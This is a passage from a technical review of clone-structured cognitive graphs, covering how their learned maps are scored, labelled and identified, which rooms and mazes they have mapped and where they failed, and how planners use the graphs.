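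To score the map, they assigned every state to a place and checked which places the learned table connects. Their first method kept a connection from place $g$ to place $g'$ if, under any action, at least one state assigned to $g$ moved to a state assigned to $g'$ with a probability above 0.01. Their second method decoded the test walk and kept only connections that the decoded path crossed in more than 0.2% of steps (20 in 10,000). *Precision* is the share of the connections a method kept that exist in the world, and *recall* is the share of the world's connections that the method kept.

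| World | Places | States | Precision, all transitions above 0.01 | Precision, decoded path only | Recall, both methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-by-four room | 16 | 21 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Corridors | 19 | 31 | 0.24 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Six-by-six room | 36 | 57 | 0.27 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Two rooms | 87 | 151 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A precision of 0.16 means about five false connections for every true one. The same trained model of the two rooms can therefore produce a perfect map or one made mostly of false connections, depending on which transitions the researcher draws.

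Nikzad and colleagues describe the weak connections as "decoding noise, not routes the agent ever takes". Their method of counting exaggerates the problem, since one weak transition between any two states is enough to connect two places. Some of the false connections may also come from how states are assigned to places. If a state is active mostly in one square and occasionally in another, it needs transitions to the neighbours of both, but the score counts transitions to the second square's neighbours as errors.

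A transition that the decoded path never uses can still affect what the model does. The planner that George and colleagues describe passes messages forward through the transition table to find how soon the goal becomes reachable. If the table gives even a small probability to moving from every state to every other, every goal looks reachable in one step. Preferring more probable routes doesn't necessarily solve this. In their table, a genuine step in the middle of a room has a probability of about one quarter, because the explorer chose at random among four actions. A genuine route of four such steps has a probability of about 0.004, so it is less probable than a single false transition with a probability of 0.01.

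It therefore matters whether a researcher prunes the model or only the picture. Viterbi training without a pseudocount prunes the model by giving transitions off the best path a probability of zero, so the drawing omits nothing the model could use. George and colleagues did something similar for a pair of overlapping rooms. They removed the unused clones, and the model still predicted perfectly once it had located itself. In gradCSCG, the formula that turns the trained numbers into probabilities never gives exactly zero, so the model keeps all the faint transitions that the picture omits. One could test whether these matter by deleting them from the table too, rescaling the rest, and checking whether the model's predictions and plans stay the same. The precision scores don't test this, because they compare the pruned graph with the floor plan, not with the full model.

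The 0.2% cutoff could remove real connections from the map of a large world. Nikzad and colleagues report that any cutoff from about 0.1% to 0.5% preserves full recall, because the walk crosses real connections hundreds of times, but it crosses them that often only in the smaller worlds. In their random walks, the agent spends equal time in each of $n$ places and tries four actions equally often, so it crosses an average connection, counting both directions, in $1/(2n)$ of its steps. In 10,000 steps, this gives about 310 crossings in the room with 16 places but only 57 in the world with 87. With 250 places, the average connection would sit exactly at the cutoff, and many real connections would disappear. A longer walk would not help, because the cutoff rises with the length of the walk. Even in a small world, a rarely used door could disappear.

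### Labels from outside the model

To find which square a state stands for, Nikzad and colleagues compare the decoded states with the agent's true positions. If $n(s,g)$ is the number of steps at which state $s$ was active while the agent was in place $g$, the label of $s$ is

$$\chi(s)=\arg\max_g n(s,g),$$

the place where it was active most often. This is a legitimate way to score a map, since the positions had no influence on training. However, someone with only the model could not produce these labels.

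The labels can also make a picture look more convincing than it should. Nikzad and colleagues include drawings that put each clone at its assigned square and omit the transitions. Their shape comes from the floor plan, so the nodes would form a neat grid even if every transition were wrong. They do show whether places that look identical have different clones. To see whether the model learned the shape of the room, we need the other drawings in the same figure, where the connections determine the layout and each node appears as the digit it produces.

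Someone with the floor plan but no record of the agent's movements could still label such a graph by matching its colours and connections to those on the plan. Without a floor plan, the labels have to be relative, such as "the brown state north of the only red state with two exits". Such labels may be enough to follow the model's predictions, but using them would be tedious in a large graph.

The accuracy of the labels depends on how we average. Over the steps of the test walk, the state's label matched the agent's true place 95% of the time in the six-by-six room and 98% of the time in the other three worlds. If we count every state equally, however often it was active, average purity falls to between 0.83 and 0.88 in the three larger worlds. The labels of rarely used states are therefore the least reliable. Purity also doesn't measure duplication, so a model with five states for every square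 could score a perfect 1.

A state can even have perfect purity and a misleading label. George and colleagues trained a CSCG on a T-shaped maze in which the agent alternated between left and right loops that shared a central stem. The model learned one set of clones for the stem before a left turn and another for the stem before a right turn. Labelling by place gives both sets the same names. Merging states with the same name then produces a map with a single stem and exits on both sides. The map is an accurate plan of the maze, but it no longer shows which way the model predicts the agent will turn.

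The same model also had two clones for some places outside the stem, and George and colleagues call these extra clones redundant. A pair of clones for the same place can therefore hold essential information or none, and the place labels don't show which.

### When two states are really one

What distinguishes them is the future. If two states produce the same observation and everything that can follow has the same probability from both, merging them changes none of the model's predictions. Computer scientists call a grouping of states that satisfies this condition a *bisimulation*. More exactly, two states $u$ and $u'$ can be in the same group only if they produce the same observation and, for every action $a$ and every group $G$,

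$$\sum_{v\in G}P(v\mid u,a)=\sum_{v\in G}P(v\mid u',a).$$

The two states don't need arrows to the same individual states, only the same total probability of entering each group.

A simple procedure finds the largest groups that meet this condition. It starts by grouping all states with the same observation. It then separates any two members of a group that have different probabilities of entering some other group, and repeats this until no such pairs remain. In the T-maze, the two clones at the top of the stem lead to different turns, so they separate in the first round. The two clones just below them now lead to different groups, so they separate in the next round, and so on down the stem. The redundant pairs elsewhere never separate.

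Learned probabilities are estimates, so two duplicate clones will rarely have exactly the same ones. The researcher has to choose another cutoff for how much difference to tolerate. A reasonable check is to merge the two clones and see whether the model predicts a new walk as well as before.

Duplicates don't harm prediction, but they make the picture harder to read and may mislead someone who counts nodes. Nikzad and colleagues report between 1.5 and 1.7 clones for a typical place. Their three larger worlds had between 1.6 and 1.7 available states per place, so the models seem to have used nearly all their clones. The reported range can't apply to the smallest world, where 20 usable states for 16 places allow an average of at most 1.25 clones per place if each state belongs to one place. The number of nodes in these graphs therefore reflects how many clones the researchers allowed at least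 as much as the size of the world.

Conversely, the world may contain more places than any model could discover. If the loop of four places instead has the observations A, B, A and B, an agent walking around it sees A, B, A, B and so on, just as it would in a loop of two places. Turning back doesn't help, because both neighbours of every A are B. The grouping procedure puts the two As together and the two Bs together, then stops. No learning algorithm can determine from any amount of walking whether the loop has two places, four or a hundred.

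If the last B becomes a C, it acts as a landmark. One A now has B as its clockwise neighbour and the other has C, so the two As separate and the model needs all four states. In a longer loop, the separation spreads outwards from the landmark, one step per round. George and colleagues call 48 states the optimum for their room, which is right only if its colours and walls distinguish every square in this way.

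The learned graph can also depend on how the model treats actions. In a corridor of three grey squares, an agent that walks into the end wall stays where it is. It sees grey whatever it does, so one state is enough to predict what it will see from any of the squares. But the table that George and colleagues use also reflects the explorer's choices. If the explorer never walks into walls, it always steps right from the left-hand end and left from the right-hand end, and those habits make all three squares distinguishable. A table that contains only the results of actions could give a smaller graph from the same walk.

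A graph that merges two real places may still show the model accurately. If the model has one state for two rooms, it can't treat them differently, so the drawing leaves out nothing that the model uses. But the drawing may not be a complete plan of the building. The model can't plan a route to one of the two rooms in particular, and if someone repaints one of them, the model will need another state.

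### Different graphs with the same predictions

Two states can be indistinguishable even if they have different futures. In *Learning Parametric-Output HMMs with Two Aliased States*, Weiss and Nadler (2015) studied hidden Markov models in which exactly two states produce the same output, as clones do. They proved that such a model is larger than necessary if the two states have the same probabilities of moving to each of the other states. If the process starts from its long-run average distribution, the model is also larger than necessary when every state that leads to the pair splits its transitions between the two in the same ratio.

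The sequences A, C, E and B, C, D show why the arrows into a clone matter as well as the arrows out of it. Suppose $C_1$ always leads to E and $C_2$ always leads to D, but A and B each lead to either clone with equal probability. Nothing before C then indicates which clone is active, so the model predicts D and E with equal probability, as it would with a single C and two equal arrows. A reader who looks only at the outgoing arrows would see two clones with different roles and could wrongly conclude that the model has learned to tell the two contexts apart.

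Two models are equivalent if they give every possible sequence of observations the same probability. *Hidden Markov Model Identifiability via Tensors* (2013) uses this definition and notes that every model has a larger equivalent. A model is *identifiable* if the only equivalent models of the same size are copies with the states renumbered.

Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, showed that if the number of states in an ordinary hidden Markov model is known, the probabilities of a limited run of consecutive observations determine the whole model, apart from how its states are numbered, for almost every choice of transition and emission tables. The exceptions have zero volume in the space of all possible tables, so a table chosen at random would practically never be one.

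The theorem gives no guarantee for CSCGs, because their clones have identical emissions by design, and tables with two identical rows have zero volume among all emission tables. Weiss and Nadler found that their models with two identical-looking states always have infinitely many equivalent models of the same size if every transition has a positive probability.

In this small example, both models have one state that produces X and two clones that produce C, and both start in X.

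| Transition | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X to X | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| X to $C_1$ | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| X to $C_2$ | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| $C_1$ to X | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| $C_1$ to $C_1$ | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| $C_1$ to $C_2$ | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| $C_2$ to X | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| $C_2$ to $C_1$ | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| $C_2$ to $C_2$ | 0.60 | 0.65 |

The sequence X, C, X has a probability of 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.36 in the first model and 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.36 in the second. The sequence X, C, C, X has a probability of 0.152 in both. The models agree on sequences of any length because each clone in the second is a blend of the clones in the first. The second model's $C_1$ is equivalent to being in the original $C_1$ with probability 3/4 and the original $C_2$ with probability 1/4, and its $C_2$ is the reverse. But if we draw only transitions above 0.1, the first picture has an arrow from $C_2$ to $C_1$ and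 the second does not. Each picture is accurate about its own model, but we cannot determine from the data which one is the true graph.

Zeros in the table restrict this freedom, because blending two states can require a negative probability to compensate, which is impossible. A sparse map of a room, where most transitions are impossible, is therefore a better candidate for a unique solution than a table full of pseudocounts. Weiss and Nadler give a procedure for checking whether any alternative remains. Their theorems don't cover a CSCG directly, because it has many clones and also has actions, which provide extra information. They credit 1992 work by Ito and colleagues with a partial answer for models in which each state always produces the same symbol, as a clone does.

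Even if the data determine the graph, a learning algorithm may be unable to find it in a reasonable time. *Learning Overcomplete HMMs* (2017) studies models with many more hidden states than observations, and describes learning models with identical-looking states as a long-standing open problem. It proves that efficient learning is possible if each state has only a few transitions, the emissions are random, and the process seldom returns to a state in fewer than $10\log_m n$ steps, where $n$ is the number of states and $m$ the number of observations. For the 48-square room, that is about 28 steps. A random walker in that room meets only the first condition. About a quarter of the time it steps straight back to the square it has just left, and the clones' emissions are fixed rather than random. Experiments show that EM succeeded in the room, but this theorem does not explain why.

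Experiments can also show whether a graph is the only candidate. Allman and colleagues point out that different starting values can help reveal multiple solutions. Researchers who already restart EM many times to find the best model could keep all the runs that fit the data equally well, merge the redundant clones in each, and compare the resulting graphs. Connections that appear in every run are much safer to interpret than those that appear in only some. However, runs that agree could still share a limitation of the data, as they would for the loop of A, B, A, B.

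## Which environments have been mapped, and where did the maps fail?

Researchers have used CSCGs to map rooms, mazes, running tracks and the surfaces of solid objects. In the table below, the two 7-by-7 rooms come from Raju and colleagues, the six-colour maze from Van de Maele and colleagues, and the rest from George and colleagues.

| Environment | Places | Distinct observations | Training steps | Result |
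|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-colour room | 48 | 4 | 50,000 | One state per square |
| Two overlapping rooms | 87 | 15 per room | 10,000 in each room | Joined correctly |
| Five rooms with the same observations | 125 | 25 | 10,000 in each room | Separate clones for each room |
| Track with four laps before a reward | 12, plus start and reward | 14 | 50 observations per run | One long chain |
| Empty 7-by-7 room, compass moves | 49 | 9 | 50,000 | One state per square |
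| Empty 7-by-7 room, agent's own viewpoint | 49 | 117 | 50,000 | Four states per square |
| Six-colour maze | 105 | 6 | Not reported | Map used for navigation |
| Empty 6-by-8 room | 48 | Varied only near the walls | 50,000 | Correct |
| Empty 9-by-11 room | 99 | Varied only near the walls | 50,000 | A few central squares merged |

The difficulty of mapping an environment depends more on how soon a walk reaches something distinctive than on the number of places. One model mapped five rooms with 125 squares in total, while another made mistakes in an empty room with 99. In a 48-square room with scattered colours, training on a 10,000-step walk recovered the room exactly when there were four colours, but not when there were fewer.

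### Joining rooms and keeping them apart

Someone who has visited two neighbourhoods on different days can plan a route between them after noticing that both visits included the same square. Psychologists call this transitive inference, which means working out how two things are related without having experienced them together.

George and colleagues built two rooms of 8 by 6 squares that shared a 3-by-3 patch in their corners. The first room also contained a decoy, a second patch with the same colours in a different position. The agent took 10,000 steps in each room and never walked from one into the other. A single CSCG trained on both walks joined the rooms at the shared patch and kept the decoy as a separate place in the first room. It could then plan routes between parts of the two rooms that the agent had never visited on the same walk.

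The decoy stayed separate because stepping out of it in the first room leads to different colours from stepping out of the shared patch, so merging the two would make predictions worse. The join is harder to explain, because the data don't require it. Two separate rooms with identical corners would have produced the same walks, and the model had enough clones to store both rooms in full. Separate maps would even have fitted the data slightly better, because the transition table also records the agent's choices, and the joined map gives some probability to steps from one room into the other that the agent never took.

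The join therefore came from training's tendency to reuse clones, which the pseudocount probably strengthened. It was correct because the researchers had designed the rooms to overlap. If an agent explored two unconnected hotel rooms with identical corners, the same tendency could produce a false connection, and a reader could not tell from the drawing that the agent had never walked through it.

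Raju and colleagues extended the test to four rooms arranged in a ring, each overlapping the next. The agent explored them in separate episodes, so it never walked the full ring. The learned graph still joined the rooms into a ring, and the model could infer the shorter route between two sections that had never appeared in the same episode. When the researchers used four separate mazes instead, the model learned four separate maps.

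Keeping maps of different rooms separate is harder when the rooms contain the same observations. George and colleagues arranged the same 25 observations differently in each of five 5-by-5 rooms. The training walk switched between rooms at irregular intervals, with no signal marking the switches. After enough training, the model had different clones for each room.

This is easier than it sounds, because a single step usually identifies the room. Each room has 20 places where one square lies directly to the right of another, and there are 600 ordered pairs of different observations. A pair the agent sees when it steps right in one room therefore has a one in 30 chance of occurring in the same arrangement in any given other room, and about an 87% chance of occurring in none of the other four.

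George and colleagues also tested five mazes made from only six kinds of observation: four corners, a vertical passage and a horizontal one. These mazes resembled each other more than the rooms did, so the model took longer to identify the current one after a switch.

The learned maps could also correct misread observations. When George and colleagues replaced about a fifth of the observations at random, the model restored 50 of 55 in the rooms and 46 of 54 in the mazes, without changing any that were already correct. Clones take time to separate by room during training. In a partly trained model, many were active in more than one room, so a map drawn too early would mix the rooms together.

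### First-person views and curved surfaces

In all these rooms, the agent moved in compass directions and saw only the square beneath it. An animal sees what is in front of it, and the view changes when it turns. Raju and colleagues therefore gave their agent three actions: step forward, turn left and turn right. It saw a patch of its surroundings, four squares long and three wide, which turned with it. The model had no direct information about which way the agent faced.

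In the graph of a 7-by-7 room with a uniform floor, each square is a ring of four states, one for each heading. Turns join the states within a ring, and forward steps connect one ring to the next. If the agent moves by compass direction instead, the same room needs only one state per square.

A reader has to name both a square and a heading to label a state in the first-person graph. An ordinary place field shows only the square, so all four clones in a ring would appear to represent the same thing. The experimenter can tell them apart only by plotting activity separately for each heading.

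The first-person task has a graph four times larger than the version with compass moves, but it is easier in one respect because its observations are less ambiguous. Its 117 views cover 196 combinations of square and heading, an average of fewer than two per view. In the compass version, all 25 interior squares produce the same observation.

Raju and colleagues also trained CSCGs on first-person walks over the surface of a cube and a bucky ball, which has the pentagons and hexagons of a traditional football. The learned graphs were correct both locally and globally, so a route around the object led back to its starting point. This is good evidence that the model doesn't depend on a flat floor. It also shows that a correct graph may have no good flat drawing, since the whole surface of a cube can't be flattened without cutting or stretching it. However, the agent was still walking on a surface,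 so the test doesn't show how the model would handle a space where it can also move up and down, such as a building with several floors.

### When the correct graph is not a floor plan

A CSCG learns whatever distinctions help it predict the agent's walk, and these may have little to do with location. In the T-maze, the simplest example, the agent alternates between left and right turns, so the graph represents the single stem corridor as two chains.

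George and colleagues tested a harder version with two routes to the same destination. Each route included stretches where the path varied at random, and the two shared up to seven consecutive squares in the middle. After training on 5,000 runs along each route, the model represented them as separate chains, even on the shared squares. When the researchers generated new paths from the model, each path stayed on the route where it had started. A graph with one state for each shared square would have allowed paths to switch routes there.

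These splits depend on how the agent behaves. If it had wandered at random through the T-maze, its last turn would not have predicted the next one, and the stem would have needed only one chain. The splits also depend on the type of transition table. In a table that contains only the results of actions, a left turn at the top of the stem leads to the left arm whatever happened before, so a second chain would not help. The double stem in the picture therefore reflects the agent's habit, and someone who took it for a plan of the maze would wrongly conclude that there were two corridors.

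The running track has a different kind of split. The agent passed the same twelve positions four times and then received a reward. Although the training sequence had no markers between laps, the model learned a separate clone for each position on each lap. These clones form a chain of 48 states, with one more state for the start and another for the reward. The chain is drawn as a line, unlike the map of the four-colour room, which also has 48 squares but is drawn as a grid.

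The model needs all 48 states because each one represents how many steps remain before the reward. After the first lap the agent observes position 1 again, but after the fourth it observes the reward, so the model must also distinguish the laps at every earlier position. Unlike the double stem, the chain reflects a rule of the task, so it would still be useful in a table that ignored the agent's habits.

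Such a chain also makes some mistakes predictable. Raju and colleagues trained a model on three laps and tested it on four. The graph had no states for a fourth lap, and the clones for the third lap were strongly active on both the third and fourth laps.

George and colleagues also trained a model on non-spatial inputs (overlapping sequences of odours) and again found separate paths through the part the sequences shared.

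*Bridging Cognitive Maps* keeps such pictures clear by learning place and task separately, in two CSCGs. It trains the first on an exploration of a W-shaped maze, with the exploration designed to include a path from every position and heading to every other, and then uses this spatial map to train the second. The first drawing shows where the agent can go, and the second shows which states it passes through when following the reward rule. This is easier to read than a single graph with several copies of each corridor, but the researcher must know in advance that the problem has these two parts.

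### Where different places share a state

The opposite error occurs when the model uses one state for places it should distinguish. In an empty room, all squares look the same except those near the walls. George and colleagues found that the model learned an empty 6-by-8 room perfectly. In a 9-by-11 room, it learned the edges well but could not tell a few squares in the middle apart.

The resulting picture looked almost perfect, but two squares in the room had become one state in the graph. To notice this, a reader would have had to count the states along a particular route, which crossed six interior squares instead of seven. The model had enough clones to give every square its own state, so a shortage of clones did not cause the error.

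The centre is difficult partly because an agent moving at random takes many steps to leave it. From the middle of the 6-by-8 room, it takes about nine steps on average to reach a square beside a wall, and in the 9-by-11 room it takes about 23. Until then it sees the same observation at every step, so only its actions give information about its position. A person would know that a step east cancels a step west, but a CSCG has to learn this from sequences that look nearly the same.

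Raju and colleagues saw the same pattern in square rooms with sides of 7, 9 and 11. Clones for the corners kept compact place fields in all three. In larger rooms, fields beside the walls were longer and those in the centre were larger, because one clone represented several neighbouring squares. They expect longer training to overcome part of the problem. An additional signal about the agent's position would also help in the middle of a room, where nothing distinctive is visible.

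Adding colours to the floor doesn't help the agent locate itself if they form a regular pattern. Raju and colleagues compared a room with a random floor pattern and one with a checkerboard floor, and found larger place fields on the checkerboard. On an ordinary checkerboard, every step to a neighbouring square switches the colour, so once the agent has seen the first square, later colours in the interior add no information about where it is. The random pattern provides more local landmarks.

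Whole rooms can share states too. Raju and colleagues trained a CSCG on two identical rooms that faced the same way and were connected by a corridor. The same clones became active at corresponding positions in both rooms. The researchers attribute this to walks in the two rooms looking identical for long stretches.

Next, the researchers tested the trained model in a layout where the rooms stood against each other, with one rotated 180 degrees. The same clones were still active in both rooms. Merging the rooms can be correct here, because if the connection between them is symmetrical, the whole building is unchanged by a half turn, and an agent without a compass could never discover which room it was in. When the researchers retrained the model with an asymmetrical connection, which removes this ambiguity, most clones were active in only one room. Giving the model an external heading signal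 also separated the rooms.

One version of the hairpin maze, a corridor folded back and forth into parallel segments, had different markers at its two ends. The model learned separate clones for the two directions of travel but reused the same clones in every segment, so its graph doesn't show how many segments the agent still has to cross. The running track posed a similar problem, with four identical laps before a distinctive reward, but there the model learned a separate set of clones for each lap. George and colleagues stopped training on the track only when the graph was perfect, so the different outcomes may partly reflect different amounts of training.

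Leaving out the actions also damages the map. George and colleagues report that a model trained only on observations partly learned the layout of a room. This makes sense because each new colour may come from a neighbour in any of four directions, and the model has no record of which way the agent moved. With the actions included, it can learn separately what lies to the north and what lies to the east.

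### Comparisons with other map learners

These experiments don't show whether another method would learn faster than a CSCG. In *Learning dynamic cognitive map with autonomous navigation*, de Tinguy, Verbelen and Dhoedt (2024) compared a CSCG with a map that grows during exploration. The environments were rooms joined by doors, and the agent saw each room as a single floor colour, so each place on the map was a whole room.

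Their agent estimates its coordinates from its own movements. When it sees a door, it adds a provisional state for the room it expects behind it, even if it goes elsewhere first. It then chooses the routes it expects to learn the most from, so it remembers unexplored doors and heads for them. The CSCG, by contrast, has a fixed set of states and can include a room only after a visit.

De Tinguy and colleagues ran each model 20 times in each layout and counted the steps it needed before it gave every correct transition a confidence of at least 60%. One version of the CSCG received only the colour, and another received the colour and the true position. The table gives the averages, rounded to whole steps except where the fewest possible steps is itself an average. In both CSCG columns, the agent navigated using its estimated location.

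| Layout | Fewest steps to visit every room | Growing map | CSCG with colour | CSCG with colour and position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3 rooms | 11 | 14 | 232 | 221 |
| 3 by 3, repeated colours | 11 | 18 | 376 | 202 |
| 4 by 4 rooms | 15 | 34 | 376 | 406 |
| 4 by 4, repeated colours | 15 | 49 | 510 | 388 |
| T-maze | 9 | 13 | 285 | 298 |
| T-maze, repeated colours | 9.5 | 14 | 593 | 283 |
| Ring of rooms | 13 | 16 | 520 | 450 |

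The growing map was faster in every layout. De Tinguy and colleagues also let the CSCG explore at random, as in the original experiments, but this made little consistent difference. The best CSCG result in each layout took 8 to 27 times as many steps as the growing map.

Much of the new model's advantage comes from assumptions built into its growing map. It learned the 3-by-3 layout in about 14 steps, but joining nine rooms takes at least eight connections, or 16 one-way crossings. The model must therefore have filled in some crossings that the agent never made. It can do this because its coordinates imply which rooms are neighbours and that a door works in both directions. De Tinguy and colleagues acknowledge that these inferred connections can be false, and they give more weight to observed ones.

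Adding the true position to the CSCG's observations doesn't give it the same advantage. The position helps distinguish rooms of the same colour, which is why it roughly halved the number of steps in the T-maze with repeated colours. But the CSCG treats the position as just another label, so nothing in the model implies that one step east of position (0, 0) is position (1, 0).

The benchmark is strong evidence that a CSCG is slow to learn a small building, especially for an agent that has to explore it in one visit. It is weaker evidence about the quality of the finished maps, which it doesn't compare, and it doesn't test readability. A map that stores coordinates can always be drawn neatly because of its design, whereas a CSCG whose graph unfolds into a grid has recovered that structure from the walk.

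Yoo, Zhou and Bornstein (2024) addressed a different weakness, the need to choose the number of clones in advance. Their version adjusts the number of states to the structure it infers from the data. On the benchmarks from the original study, it performed just as well and used resources more efficiently. This could reduce the spare states that clutter a drawing, but it would not necessarily solve the problem in the 9-by-11 room, where clones were already plentiful.

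### What the tested worlds have in common

The worlds in these experiments are small. In the first table, the largest total is 125 squares, spread over five rooms of 25, and the largest connected maze has 105. George and colleagues also mapped a maze of sixteen joined rooms. Nikzad and colleagues repeated several of the original tests with gradCSCG, in worlds of 16 to 87 places.

The mapped environments are also static. Their colours and walls normally stay the same throughout training, so every visit to a square adds evidence about the same set of transitions. Even when five rooms alternated without warning, each room stayed the same. A person walking through the agent's path, or furniture moved every day, would break the assumption that taking a given action in a given place has a stable result. Nikzad and colleagues list changing environments among the settings they have not tested.

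Space and movement are also discrete. The agent occupies one square or point at a time and chooses from a few actions, which keeps the graph sparse. In the first-person rooms, for example, each state has at most three outgoing transitions. A person can check a graph this sparse by following its transitions one at a time.

Nearly all the spatial tests are two-dimensional, including the cube and the bucky ball, where the agent could walk only on the surface. The running track is simpler still, since its graph is a single line.

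## What can a person check or change by reading the graph?

The model plans with the same transition table that the drawing shows, so a route traced on the drawing should match the route the model takes. The two can differ if pruning removed transitions from the drawing but left them in the model, or if the planner uses something outside the graph.

### Planning as inference

During training, the model infers the hidden states from a record of observations and actions. For planning, George and colleagues fix the current state and the goal, and the model infers the actions and observations that connect them. The goal can be one particular clone or any clone of a chosen observation.

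A forward pass starts with all the probability on the current state and spreads it along the arrows, one step at a time. It stops when the goal first has a nonzero probability, which gives the length of the shortest route. A backward pass then recovers the actions. One version keeps only the best route to each state:

$$m_0(\text{start})=1,\qquad m_{n+1}(v)=\max_{u,a}\,m_n(u)\,T(u,a,v).$$

Here $m_n(v)$ is the probability of the most probable $n$-step route to $v$. The program records which $u$ and $a$ gave each maximum, then follows these choices back from the goal.

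Suppose the agent is at the left end of the corridor of grey, white and grey squares, and its goal is the right-hand grey clone. After one step, all the probability is on white. After two, it is divided between the two grey clones, so the goal is two steps away. Only a step right from white reaches the goal, and only a step right from the left end reaches white, so the plan is to step right twice.

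A person can find the length of the shortest route by counting arrows, but the drawing may not show which of several equally short routes the model will choose. That choice also depends on the explorer's habits, which are part of the table. Suppose the explorer chose equally among the moves that kept it inside a six-by-eight room. Each step then has a probability of one quarter from an interior square and one third from a square beside a wall. There are 792 shortest routes between opposite corners, each 12 steps long. The two that follow the walls are each about 20 times as probable as a route that stays in the interior for as long as possible, so a planner that picks the most probable route will follow the walls. A person would need the numbers on the arrows to predict this.

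Shading each state in the drawing by its current probability also shows where the model estimates the agent to be. George and colleagues plotted these probabilities over time for the two overlapping rooms, where a decoy patch looks the same as the patch the rooms share. While the agent stayed inside the shared patch, clones for both patches were active. As soon as it stepped outside, only the correct set remained active, even after it returned.

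Single steps are the easiest predictions to check. In the worlds that Nikzad and colleagues tested, the strongest arrow for an action led to the right place 97% to 100% of the time, even though the unpruned maps contained many weak, false arrows. But they have not yet connected their model to a planner, which might follow those false arrows.

### Blocked paths and locked doors

George and colleagues tested what happens when an obstacle blocks a planned route. The first plan went through the obstacle because the graph had no record of it. When an action failed, the agent planned again from where it stood and found a way around. Someone reading the graph would have made the same mistake and could have predicted the detour.

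Raju and colleagues trained a model on four square rooms connected by two-way doors, with different visual cues in each room, then edited the graph's transition table by hand. One edit locked a single door in both directions, and the other made every door one-way, so that the agent could only travel anticlockwise. The planned routes adapted to both edits. With one-way doors, for example, reaching the next room clockwise means going through three doors instead of one, which a person can see by following the arrows.

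Neither edit changed the place fields. A locked door removes only a few of the many paths to a given square, and it doesn't change what the agent sees there. The transition graph directly shows that the model's routes changed, but someone who monitored only the place fields would have missed it.

An edit to a passage has to cover every clone that uses it. The graph of the alternating T-maze has two chains for the stem, so deleting an arrow in only one of them closes the corridor only on every other lap. Redundant clones cause the same problem. Place labels help because they can reveal all the states that share a location.

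### An old map in a new room

A learned graph can also serve as a template for a room with the same layout but different observations. George and colleagues trained a CSCG on a six-by-eight room, then kept its transition table fixed and reset its emission table. In the new room, the agent recorded only 20 pairs of actions and observations along the edge. The researchers ran EM on these pairs to learn which observation each visited state now produced.

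The model then planned a shortcut back to the start through squares the agent had never visited. It produced the actions to take but couldn't predict what the agent would see on the way. From another starting point, its route matched the one found by Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths in a graph. This comes close to testing whether a person can predict the model's plans, because a person can apply Dijkstra's algorithm to the drawing by hand.

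So few observations were enough partly because the old graph already contained the effects of every action, and because a walk that touches all four walls can fit the learned grid in only one position. But reusing the old graph assumes that the unvisited part of the new room is like the old one. If the new room has a pillar in the middle, the drawing will show a route through it.

*Graph schemas as abstractions for transfer learning, inference, and planning* tested reusing graphs in rooms they don't quite fit. The agent has several reusable graphs, called schemas. It learns new emissions for each one as it walks, then picks the schema that makes its observations most probable. The rooms came in five shapes and three sizes, and the schemas were learned only from the medium size. The agent had identified the right shape in every case by step 95. In this test, it reused both the graph and the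 knowledge of which states had looked alike in the original room.

The agent navigated gradually less accurately, and had to replan more often, as the new room's size or shape differed more from the schema. For larger rooms, the researchers gave every state a small probability of leading to itself, so that the model could treat an extra step across the floor as no movement. Without these self-transitions, the agent never reached the goal in the larger rooms. Anyone predicting its behaviour from the original drawing, which lacks these self-transitions, would have been wrong.

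### One graph and two planners

The original planner looks for a route to the goal, but sometimes the agent should find out where it is first. Van de Maele, Dhoedt and colleagues (2023), in *Integrating cognitive map learning and active inference for planning in ambiguous environments*, added this ability. Active inference is a theory in which an agent chooses actions both to reach preferred outcomes and to reduce its uncertainty. It scores a plan $\pi$ by its expected free energy, which for a future step is approximately

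$$G(\pi)\approx-\mathbb{E}\bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(Q(s\mid o,\pi)\,\Vert\,Q(s\mid\pi)\bigr)\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log P(o)\bigr].$$

The first term measures how much the next observation $o$ would change the agent's estimate $Q$ of its state $s$. The second measures how well the expected outcome fits its preferences $P$. Lower scores are better, so a detour can be worthwhile if it gives the agent useful information.

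The planner used the transition probabilities that the CSCG had learned, but Van de Maele and colleagues removed rarely reached states and added one undesirable state, where the agent would end up if it tried an impossible action. They compared this planner with a greedy one, which guessed the current state according to its probability and headed for the goal. Each agent had 400 trials per task, and the table gives average steps for successful trials only.

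| Task | Success, greedy planner | Success, active inference | Steps, greedy planner | Steps, active inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open four-by-four room | 100% | 100% | Similar | Similar |
| Maze with two common colours and one green goal | 98.5% | 100% | 10.92 | 7.92 |
| T-maze with a cue behind the agent | 56.75% | 100% | 4.5 | 5 |

In the T-maze, the reward was behind one of two doors, and going through either door ended the trial. The cue showed which door was correct, but the agent started facing away from it. The active inference agent turned around to look before choosing. The greedy agent usually guessed, and did slightly better than chance because it sometimes turned around by accident.

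These results support using the new planner in ambiguous places. They also show that the graph alone isn't enough to predict what an agent will do, since the two agents learned their maps in the same way but behaved very differently. The graph can show that looking at the cue would reveal which door is correct, but to know whether the agent will look, we also need to know how it plans.

*Bridging Cognitive Maps* gives a stronger example of prediction from a graph. Its agent moves through a W-shaped maze where rewards appear in the left, centre, right and centre corridors, in that order. The agent's separate graph for this rule has four states. Two of them are for the centre, because the next goal from there depends on which side corridor the agent has just visited. From either side corridor, the next goal is always the centre.

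A reader could therefore predict that an agent that lost its memory of the previous step in the rule would still choose correctly from the sides but have to guess from the centre. This happened when the researchers stopped the rule model from carrying its state forward. The intact agent chose correctly from the centre over 80% of the time, while the impaired agent performed at chance there but did as well as before from the sides. With three rules in the graph, the current corridor no longer determines the next goal even from the sides, and the impairment made choices there worse too.

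The graph was less useful for predicting what the impaired agent would do instead. After learning one rule, the impaired agent still followed the correct pattern 49% of the time and went back and forth between two corridors 38% of the time. These proportions depended on a separate table of action habits from training, which determined the agent's actions when it lost its memory.

### Labels that move

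The names that people give to states are less reliable than the arrows. A clone's activity at step $n$ is its probability given everything the agent has seen and done so far:

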